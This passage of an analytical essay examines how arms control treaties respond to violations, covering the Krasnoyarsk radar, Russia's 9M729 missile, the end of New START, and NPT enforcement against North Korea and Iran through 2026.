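The Soviet government expected Washington to find the radar and treat it as a technical matter. Iklé had worried about this kind of violator, one who expects detection but not much of a response. Former Soviet officials have said that the military wanted to close a gap in its early-warning coverage, and that building at a lawful site at Norilsk, on permafrost, would have been difficult and expensive. Some US Defense Department officials suspected that Moscow had chosen the site to direct a national missile defence, but members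 of Congress who visited in 1987 thought the radar was poorly suited to that job.

Soviet diplomats at first claimed that the radar would track satellites, which even critics of the Reagan administration found unconvincing. Under Gorbachev they offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and England, then to remove the equipment in return for a promise not to leave the treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on demolition each time. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation".

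American pressure was persistent but carried few penalties. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing SALT II, a 1979 treaty the United States had never ratified, in response to Soviet violations in general, but he devised no penalty for the radar itself. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. Koch and colleagues credit the outcome both to American firmness and to Gorbachev's wish for closer relations with the West. The case cannot show how much each contributed, because six years of firmness produced a result only after the Soviet leadership and its priorities had changed.

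The radar never went into service, so the Soviet Union gained no military advantage from it. The ABM Treaty survived for nearly thirteen years after the admission. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty forbade, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The State Department had reported no activity by the other side in 1998 that raised questions about compliance. Koch and colleagues conclude that the treaty's end had nothing to do with Krasnoyarsk.

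### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspections ran for the three years in which the two sides destroyed their missiles and for ten years afterward, ending in 2001. That had seemed long enough in 1987. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile, now known as the 9M729, based on evidence that American intelligence had found without inspectors.

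The United States then stayed in the treaty for another five years. Obama administration officials repeatedly told Russia to get rid of the missiles and launchers. In 2015 they were considering economic measures and a range of military responses, but they took no public action. In 2018 the Trump administration decided to pursue a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, partly in response to the violation. The treaty covered only land-based missiles, so this would have penalized Russia without putting the United States in breach. Russian officials at first did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed, and later maintained that its range was legal.

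The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Russia fared better than the Soviet Union had in the radar dispute, because it kept the missile and no treaty forbade it any longer. The missile probably improved Russia's military position against the United States only modestly, since Russia could already put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and another launcher on land did not endanger American submarines. It mattered more to European countries within range, because mobile launchers on land are hard to find.

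When Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he also complained about China. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kinds it denied to the United States and Russia. Trump's government said it would stay if Russia verifiably destroyed its banned missiles within the six-month notice period. Russia did not, so nobody learned whether compliance would have saved the treaty.

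### New START, from suspension to expiry

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, and it required regular inspections and exchanges of data. It took effect in 2011 for ten years. In 2021 the parties extended it for five more, the only extension it permitted, so both governments knew from then on that it would end in February 2026.

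Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation but pledged to keep to the numerical limits. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he argued that the earlier treaties had come from a climate of trust that no longer existed. The Biden administration called the decision irresponsible and withheld some data in return, but did not withdraw from the treaty.

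This breach was unlike the other two because Russia announced it. Russia gave up the treaty's verification but promised to keep to its limits. Observers could no longer be sure that it was doing so, though the limits were high enough to leave a wide margin. Kristensen and Korda estimate that both countries had more deployed warheads in January 2026 than the treaty's limit of 1,550, but this is not evidence of cheating, because the estimates include the weapons held at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it could carry.

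In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reports that Trump did not respond, but Daryl Kimball, who heads a group that campaigns for disarmament, writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

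Each government blames the other. The Trump administration considered the treaty obsolete because it left out China, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include it. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, instead told the state agency Sputnik that the United States had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). He probably meant the stored warheads that the United States could load back onto its missiles. According to Kristensen and Korda, the United States had about 1,930 usable warheads in storage and Russia about 2,600, though not all of them fit long-range missiles. Either country could therefore exceed the old ceiling, but the other would respond.

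A few days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement (*(Just Like) New START is Over*). Those talks did not follow. In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone, but that no such dialogue was under way (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). By August, the six months were over, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

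### The Shenzhen declaration and China's place outside the limits

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and issued a short joint declaration. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they gave no date for this dialogue and did not mention negotiating a three-way reduction treaty. Putin added that the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Because it sets no limits, it contains almost nothing that a party could breach.

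In January 2022, the same three countries, with France and the United Kingdom, had already endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Kimball points out that the earlier text, unlike the Shenzhen declaration, also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

The day after the summit, Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point. But he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with the United States alone or among all three, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. He also said that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks separately from everything else that affects strategic stability. In December, Kimball reported that there were still no negotiations in any format. Some older cooperation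 has continued after the treaties ended. The United States and Russia still notify each other of certain missile launches and run crisis communication centres around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

China's build-up broke no numerical limit, because China had never accepted one. Its arsenal grew from between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026, according to SIPRI figures cited by RTVE. China refuses to join the United States and Russia in reductions, arguing that their arsenals are far larger. In August 2025 its foreign ministry called the idea "unreasonable and unrealistic", according to a Reuters report cited in Digi24's *China respinge ideea de a participa la negocieri cu SUA și Rusia*. American and Chinese officials held consultations in November 2023, but China later suspended them over US arms sales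 to Taiwan.

A limit agreed with Russia also limits what the United States can deploy against China, and a government that wants to deter both may want more weapons than one that faces a single rival. The treaty can then lose its value to one party even if the other keeps every rule. It is hard to judge whether this was the main American motive for letting the limits lapse in 2026. Another year of limits would not have prevented talks with Beijing, and China still had very few warheads deployed. An official worried about the 2030s could answer that preparations take years and that each extension delays them. But letting the limits lapse did not bring China into talks either.

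The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China might accept a voluntary promise, made jointly with the United States and Russia, to respect New START's ceiling of 700 deployed launchers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has observed that China would probably stay below that ceiling even if it loaded every launcher it has. The promise would therefore restrict China very little. The think tank also warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

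### Whether violations end treaties

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | New START suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Early-warning radar far inland | Land-based missile of a banned range | No inspections or data |
| How it came to light | US intelligence, 1983 | US intelligence, public in 2014 | Russia announced it, 2023 |
| How long the United States stayed | 18 years, until it gave notice | 5 years | 3 years, to the end of the term |
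| Main response | Demand for demolition | Protests, a planned sea-launched missile, then exit | Withheld data in return |
| Violator's military gain | None | Modest, but Russia kept the missile | Probably small, hard to check |
| How the treaty ended | US withdrawal, 2002 | US withdrawal, 2019 | Expiry, 2026 |

There are two ways to read this record. On one, violations destroy treaties. On the other, a treaty ends when a party no longer wants it, and a violation at most supplies the reason. A simple inequality helps to tell them apart. Let B be what a party gains from a treaty that the other side observes, H the harm that a violation does to it, and X what it expects to gain without any treaty. It has reason to stay while

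B − H > X.

Suppose that B is 10 and H is 3. If X is 5, the party stays despite the violation. If X is 8, it leaves, though it would have stayed if the other side had complied. If X is 11, it leaves whatever the other side does. The violation ends the treaty only in the second case, but a government in the third can cite it in exactly the same terms.

The ABM Treaty fits the second reading best. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the violation and left later, because it had come to value missile defences more than the treaty. With New START, the suspension did not do enough harm to make Washington leave, and the treaty's expiry date had been set before the suspension. The breach may still have helped prevent a renewal, because a treaty with a fixed term needs a successor, and it is harder to negotiate one with a government that is refusing inspections and fighting a war in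 Europe.

The INF Treaty is the best candidate for a treaty that ended because of a violation. Russia had a missile that the treaty banned. Two American administrations of different parties objected to it, and the second withdrew, citing the missile. But Trump also complained about China, which suggests that X had risen as well. Since Russia never destroyed the missiles, the record does not show whether X was closer to 8 or to 11.

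Broader comparisons reach different conclusions, partly because the people who made them had different aims. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, want the United States to continue with arms control and argue that cheating need not end an agreement or prevent the next one. They use selected examples rather than a systematic sample. They note that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while earlier Soviet violations were still unresolved, and that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead to widespread violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

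They count SALT II among the agreements that survived Soviet cheating, but Reagan stopped observing it as part of his response to that cheating. Some restraint remained, since he promised to deploy no more strategic launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, is a more persuasive example. The United States cited Russian violations when it left, but the flights had given it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, four years after concerns about Russian compliance arose. A party can therefore benefit from a treaty that the other side is partly breaking, and it loses that benefit if it leaves.

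Koch and colleagues, who are sceptical of arms control, doubt that the ABM Treaty or the two SALT agreements on offensive arms brought the United States significant security benefits, and they advise governments to "verify but still don't trust". They ask the same twelve questions about four cases: Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. This makes the cases easy to compare, but all four involve a state that had cheated, as they acknowledge. The cases therefore cannot show how often treaties prevent cheating or how much a violation shortens a treaty's life. Measuring the effect on a treaty's life would require comparing treaties that were violated with similar ones that were not, and Egel and Vaynman's examples do not provide that comparison either.

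The four cases can show how enforcement goes once a violation has occurred. Koch and colleagues judge that the most important factor is which side cares more. Germany complied better in the 1920s when Britain and France acted together, but by 1927 both were tired of enforcing the limits, while the German military still wanted to escape them. The Allies put up with German breaches for years, and it was Germany that ended the agreement, when Hitler openly renounced the limits in 1935. The Allies only protested.

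The two works propose different but compatible responses to this. Koch and colleagues want governments to decide before signing which violations are likely and how they would respond, and to sign only agreements that clearly serve their interests. Egel and Vaynman want penalties written into the treaty, because the usual punishment for cheating is to leave, which also ends whatever the treaty still does well. A penalty that both sides know in advance, and that the injured party can impose without leaving, would have been useful in the five years when Washington could do little about the 9M729 except protest.

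The Krasnoyarsk radar is the only one of the four cases that Koch and colleagues count as a success, and the only one with just two parties. They infer that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce. One success is weak evidence, especially when it owed so much to Gorbachev, but they also give a reason to expect the pattern. America's allies agreed that the radar was illegal but doubted that it was very serious. If they had been parties to the ABM Treaty, they would probably not have held out for six years until the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

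## When one member breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States could hold out alone in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was the only other party to the ABM Treaty. A country that suspects a breach of the NPT has to persuade many other governments, some of them friendly to the accused state.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. The agency measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent in a typical weapon. The IAEA aims to detect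 the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month.

If inspectors find a discrepancy or cannot get access, the director general informs the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. By majority vote, the Board can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, call on it to correct the violation, and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board itself can do little more to penalise the state than end technical aid. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force, but only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes the measure. Any of the five permanent members, which are also the states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, can therefore protect a violator.

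Iklé hardly foresaw this role for the Security Council, which Roberts called the court of last resort for non-compliance and withdrawal. Roberts thought its success would depend on whether the major powers had enough of a stake in arms control to cooperate. He also noted that such procedures rely heavily on a few interested governments to start them, above all the United States, whose interest he called episodic.

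A member can also leave. Under Article X, it must decide that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests and explain those events in its three months' notice. Nobody has to approve the withdrawal. The Security Council can discuss it during the notice period, but the treaty does not specify a response. Under the general law of treaties, leaving does not excuse earlier breaches. But a member's main safeguards agreement normally lapses when it leaves, so inspectors lose their right of entry when it is most needed. Moving quickly to a weapon is also easier because the treaty lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection.

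### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

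The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty, and even then China abstained. After talks with American diplomats, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, which destroyed the best evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Clinton administration pressed for sanctions and considered bombing the site. That October the two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under inspection, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to bomb-making. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decision.

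The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, and the Council took no action. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

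The IAEA found the discrepancy within months of starting its inspections, and more than thirteen years passed between North Korea's first notice of withdrawal and its first nuclear test. But the governments that mattered could not agree on a response. Bombing Yongbyon might have started a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China did not want to bring down a neighbouring government. In the earlier formula for deterring a cheater, p, the chance of detection, was high, but r, the chance of an effective response, was low. The Agreed Framework at least delayed the programme, since North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon while the freeze held.

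### Iraq, Libya and Syria

Before 2025, the Board had found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's case was minor, and its new government reported the breach itself after the 1989 revolution. The table compares the other five.

| State | Breach | What happened to the programme | Did it get the bomb? | Did other members follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
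| Iraq | Secret enrichment in the 1980s | Inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 war | No | None built a bomb, though fear of Iraq probably encouraged Iran |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium | Continued after it left the treaty | Yes, tested in 2006 | No |
| Libya | Secret purchase of enrichment equipment | Libya gave it up in 2003 | No | No |
| Syria | Undeclared reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 | No | No |
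| Iran | Undeclared material and activities | Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb by December 2026 | Not so far |

Iraq, Libya and Syria all failed to get a bomb, but the ordinary procedure contributed little to this. The Council acted firmly against Iraq only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, when the Council could make disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Libya, which had been buying equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, gave up its programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States. During the talks, the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted. Libya also wanted to end its isolation. The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, nearly four years after the Israeli strike, and the Council did nothing.

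Libya's disarmament may also have made later bargains harder. Rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

### Iran, from the first referral to the war

The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, and the major powers acted together. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted strict limits, including a 3.67 per cent ceiling on enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran was complying at the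 time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), but it later exceeded the limits in stages.

By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities, or enough for ten bombs if enriched further. A state that has reached 60 per cent has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. But the NPT sets no limit on enrichment, and a declared stock is not in itself a breach. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

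Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants central to the programme. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, though full inspections had not resumed.

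On 28 February 2026, during negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba replaced him in March. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. A memorandum in June halted most of the fighting and gave the two sides sixty days to reach a nuclear agreement. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that any Iranian pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026).

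No agreement followed. The US navy continued to blockade Iranian ports, and in mid-November American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials claimed to have plans to break the blockade (CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*).

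### The missing uranium and the second referral

In June 2026 the IAEA Board told Iran to declare what remained of its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Iran did not comply, and on 9 September the Board voted to report it to the Security Council, the first referral of Iran in twenty years. Twenty-three states voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act.

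Neither country had stopped the Council from acting in 2006. The Board's case against Iran was hardly weaker in 2026, since Iran openly refused access that its safeguards agreement requires. But relations among the permanent members were much worse, and the United States had bombed the sites inspectors wanted to see.

Grossi said on 18 November that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the 60 per cent uranium about eighteen months earlier (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). This is the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors confirm that the material is what they last counted. The gap far exceeds the agency's one-month goal. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, enough for nearly five bombs by its measure, but it does not know how much survived in total. Even if inspectors return and find 300 kg, they may be unable to tell whether the rest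 is under rubble or in another tunnel.

In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. It also described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran probably keeps much of the stock. Iran had told the agency in June 2025 about another enrichment plant in the Isfahan complex, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. They have still not seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reported in November that inspectors had visited only the power reactor at Bushehr, in September, since the war of 2026 began.

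Iran has named several conditions for letting inspectors back. It told the IAEA in November that inspections could not resume under threat of American attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, then said that the agency could not demand access without condemning the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspections and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

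Iran's mission in Vienna also claimed that attackers could use the inspectors' information to choose targets. That fear fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which openness that reassures a rival can also help it attack. It is a plausible reason for hiding uranium that Iran has moved since the strikes, but a much weaker one for keeping inspectors away from the ruins of plants whose locations are well known.

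### Does force enforce the treaty?

The case for the strikes is that they stopped the plants, which the Board and the Council had not done. Iran could no longer add to its stock of 60 per cent uranium there. Even the Arms Control Association, which regards the June 2025 strikes as illegal, accepts that they set the programme back. Trump said in November 2026 that he would "do it again" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, praised him for not leaving the problem to a later president.

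Opponents of the strikes point out that Iran still has the key materials and technologies for a bomb. In the Arms Control Association's assessment, the attacks of 2026 did not fundamentally alter the programme's status. Iran has also used its grievance over the attacks to keep inspectors out. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the conflict had had a "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime" (IAEA, 2026). Eslami says that Iran built underground because of the threat of attack. In late November a Washington research group reported fast construction inside a mountain 62 km from both Isfahan and Natanz. The group thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

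The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial that supports the strikes, objects that this confuses cause and effect. It argues that Iran's uranium stockpile and refusal to account for it led to the bombing, and that openness is the best protection against attack. The stockpile certainly came before the strikes. But inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants until then, which allowed the IAEA to estimate the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, so Iran's refusal to account for that uranium came afterwards. The inspectors' presence also did not protect Iran from attack, although Iran had left their older questions unanswered.

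Both sides may be right about the effects they describe, so the net result depends on which is larger. The risk that Iran gets a bomb is the chance that its leaders decide to build one multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose that before the strikes the first was 20 per cent and the second 50 per cent, for a risk of 10 per cent. If the damage halves the chance of success to 25 per cent, the strikes reduce the risk as long as the chance of a decision to build stays below 40 per cent. But if the loss of inspectors makes a secret effort easier and the chance of success falls only to 40 per cent, the benefit disappears once the chance of a decision reaches 25 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the Iranian leadership knows the real chance that it will decide to build a bomb.

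Earlier strikes give mixed guidance. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war ten years later. Syria apparently did not try again after the 2007 strike, but it had lost a single reactor built with North Korean help, and a civil war broke out less than four years later. Iran resembles Iraq more closely, because it can make its own centrifuges and has spread its work over many sites. Unlike Iraq in 1981, it also has a large stock of uranium close to weapons grade.

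The strikes therefore probably bought time, but nobody can say how much while the uranium is missing. They may also need repeating. Benjamin Netanyahu sought American approval for another attack in late November, according to an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat, although his office denied it. Each further strike would depend more on intelligence agencies, because inspectors can no longer say where the uranium is.

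### Calls in Tehran to leave the treaty

Members of the Iranian parliament filed a fast-track bill to leave the NPT in late March 2026, a month after the war began. Lawmakers pressed for its approval again in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, revise the defence doctrine and establish "the necessary deterrence", according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). The request carries more weight than another bill because it came from the body that unanimously elected Mojtaba Khamenei in March, not from a faction of hardline legislators. Parliament debated the same questions the next day (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and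 exit from NPT*, 2026).

Iran's leadership, not its parliament, decides whether to leave the treaty. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported that Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would urgently pass a law once the leadership had decided. At that point Iran was still a member and still officially maintained that it did not seek nuclear weapons.

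Iran was already threatening to leave the treaty in January 2020, when its foreign minister said it would do so if European governments took its case to the Security Council. The IAEA Board sent the case there in September 2026, and more than two months later Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

Membership constrains Iran little at present, because Iran keeps inspectors away from its important sites while remaining in the treaty. A formal exit would give the United States and Israel three months' warning and a clearer reason to attack. It would also embarrass Russia, which supplies the fuel for Bushehr and, according to Kommersant, does not want Iran to leave. These reasons to stay would weaken if Iran's leaders concluded that another attack was coming whatever they did. They might also weaken if Iran had a new enrichment plant that could survive bombing.

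### Why the dominoes have mostly stood

Even if Iran builds a bomb, the treaty may still contain the damage, depending on how many other states follow. If each new nuclear-armed state leads an average of R others to build the bomb, the spread accelerates when R is above 1. When R is below 1, the spread dies out after an average of R/(1 − R) more states, which is one when R is 0.5 and nine when R is 0.9.

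Many forecasters have in effect assumed a high R. Officials in Washington worried in 1960 about twenty-five nuclear-armed states, and in 1963 President Kennedy spoke of fifteen to twenty-five in the 1970s. A United Nations panel warned in 2004 that the erosion of the NPT could become irreversible and end in a "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, becoming the ninth of today's nuclear-armed states, and no other state has joined them since. South Africa built six bombs before it joined the NPT, but dismantled them.

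History gives some support to the idea that one country's bomb leads others to build their own. The Soviet Union built its bomb in response to the American one, India's programme was in large part a response to China's 1964 test, and Pakistan's was a response to India. But neither India nor Pakistan belonged to the NPT, and no member has yet built a bomb because another member broke the treaty.

In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), the American political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that fear of a proliferation cascade led the United States to put more effort into preventing one, and that this effort is an important reason why it did not happen. Sceptics had argued that reactive proliferation was always rare and that forecasts of a cascade were therefore exaggerated. Miller found that China's 1964 test had stirred more interest in nuclear weapons than the sceptics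 allowed. Taiwan, for example, began a weapons programme after the test, and American pressure stopped it in the 1970s and again in 1988.

This kind of argument is hard to refute, because the absence of a cascade could be evidence that the warnings worked. Historians can test it in single cases by asking whether a government wanted the bomb and what changed its mind. Taiwan's case supports Miller well, but Japan's supports him less clearly, because secret Japanese studies in the late 1960s advised against a bomb partly on the grounds that it would leave Japan isolated and less secure.

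*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions look weaker than they are because their failures are easier to see than their successes. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, and for years they did not stop Iran. But American laws of the late 1970s threatened to cut off aid to states that pursued the bomb, which gave governments that depended on the United States good reason not to start. The states that went ahead were those with little to lose.

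Suppose twenty states are tempted to build nuclear weapons, the threat of sanctions deters sixteen, and sanctions later stop one of the four that go ahead. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of 25 per cent, though the policy worked in seventeen cases out of twenty. No one knows how many states the threat has really deterred, and its effect is difficult to separate from that of the NPT, which spread in the same years. The threat also works only if the United States is willing to carry it out. In the 1980s the United States waived its sanctions on Pakistan, whose help it needed against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan completed its bomb.

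Alliances also reduce the demand for bombs. The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which is probably the main reason neither followed North Korea in building its own. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and dropped it under American pressure. Recent polls have found that around seven in ten South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb. In 2023 their government reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT in a declaration that also gave it a larger say in American nuclear planning.

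Most governments never needed this much persuasion, because they have no enemy against whom a bomb would help or would lose too much trade and investment by seeking one. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compared East Asia with the Middle East and argued that leaders whose power rests on economic growth and openness to the world have been the most willing to renounce nuclear weapons.

An Iranian bomb would be a harder test of the treaty than North Korea's. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Saudi Arabia depends heavily on American arms and protection, which should restrain it if Miller is right. But it has no alliance treaty like Japan's, and if the United States wanted its help against Iran, it might waive the penalties, as it did for Pakistan. If Saudi Arabia alone followed Iran, that would not be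 a cascade, but it would be the first time one NPT member had built a bomb in response to another.

### The failed Review Conference of 2026

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years. In 2026, diplomats from 130 states negotiated in New York for four weeks, until 22 May, but failed to agree on an eight-page final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason for the failure was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the final draft left out an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

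Observers differ on how much the dispute over Iran explains the conference's outcome. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), Goodman compared it with the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, each over a single regional issue. He concluded that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one part of the text, so a compromise over Iran might not have been enough.

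Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The longer record is less alarming, because the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a final document (Inside Justice, *NPT RevCon 2005 Ends Without Consensus*, 2005). That makes six of the eleven held so far. Final documents are not legally binding, so the latest failure left every member's duties unchanged. Unlike New START, the treaty needs no successor, because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

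The failures say more about whether members can act together, and here the rules of each body matter.

| Body | What it can do about a breach | How it decides | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Find non-compliance and report it | Majority vote | Nobody |
| Security Council | Impose sanctions or authorise force | Nine votes of fifteen and no veto | Any of the five permanent members |
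| Review Conference | Agree on what the treaty requires and on further steps | Consensus | Any member, including the accused |

In 2026 only the Board, which has the weakest penalties, reached a decision against Iran. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that members still voiced strong support for the treaty but had been weak in following through. This could continue for a long time, with nearly every member keeping its own promise while the membership as a whole does little about one that does not.

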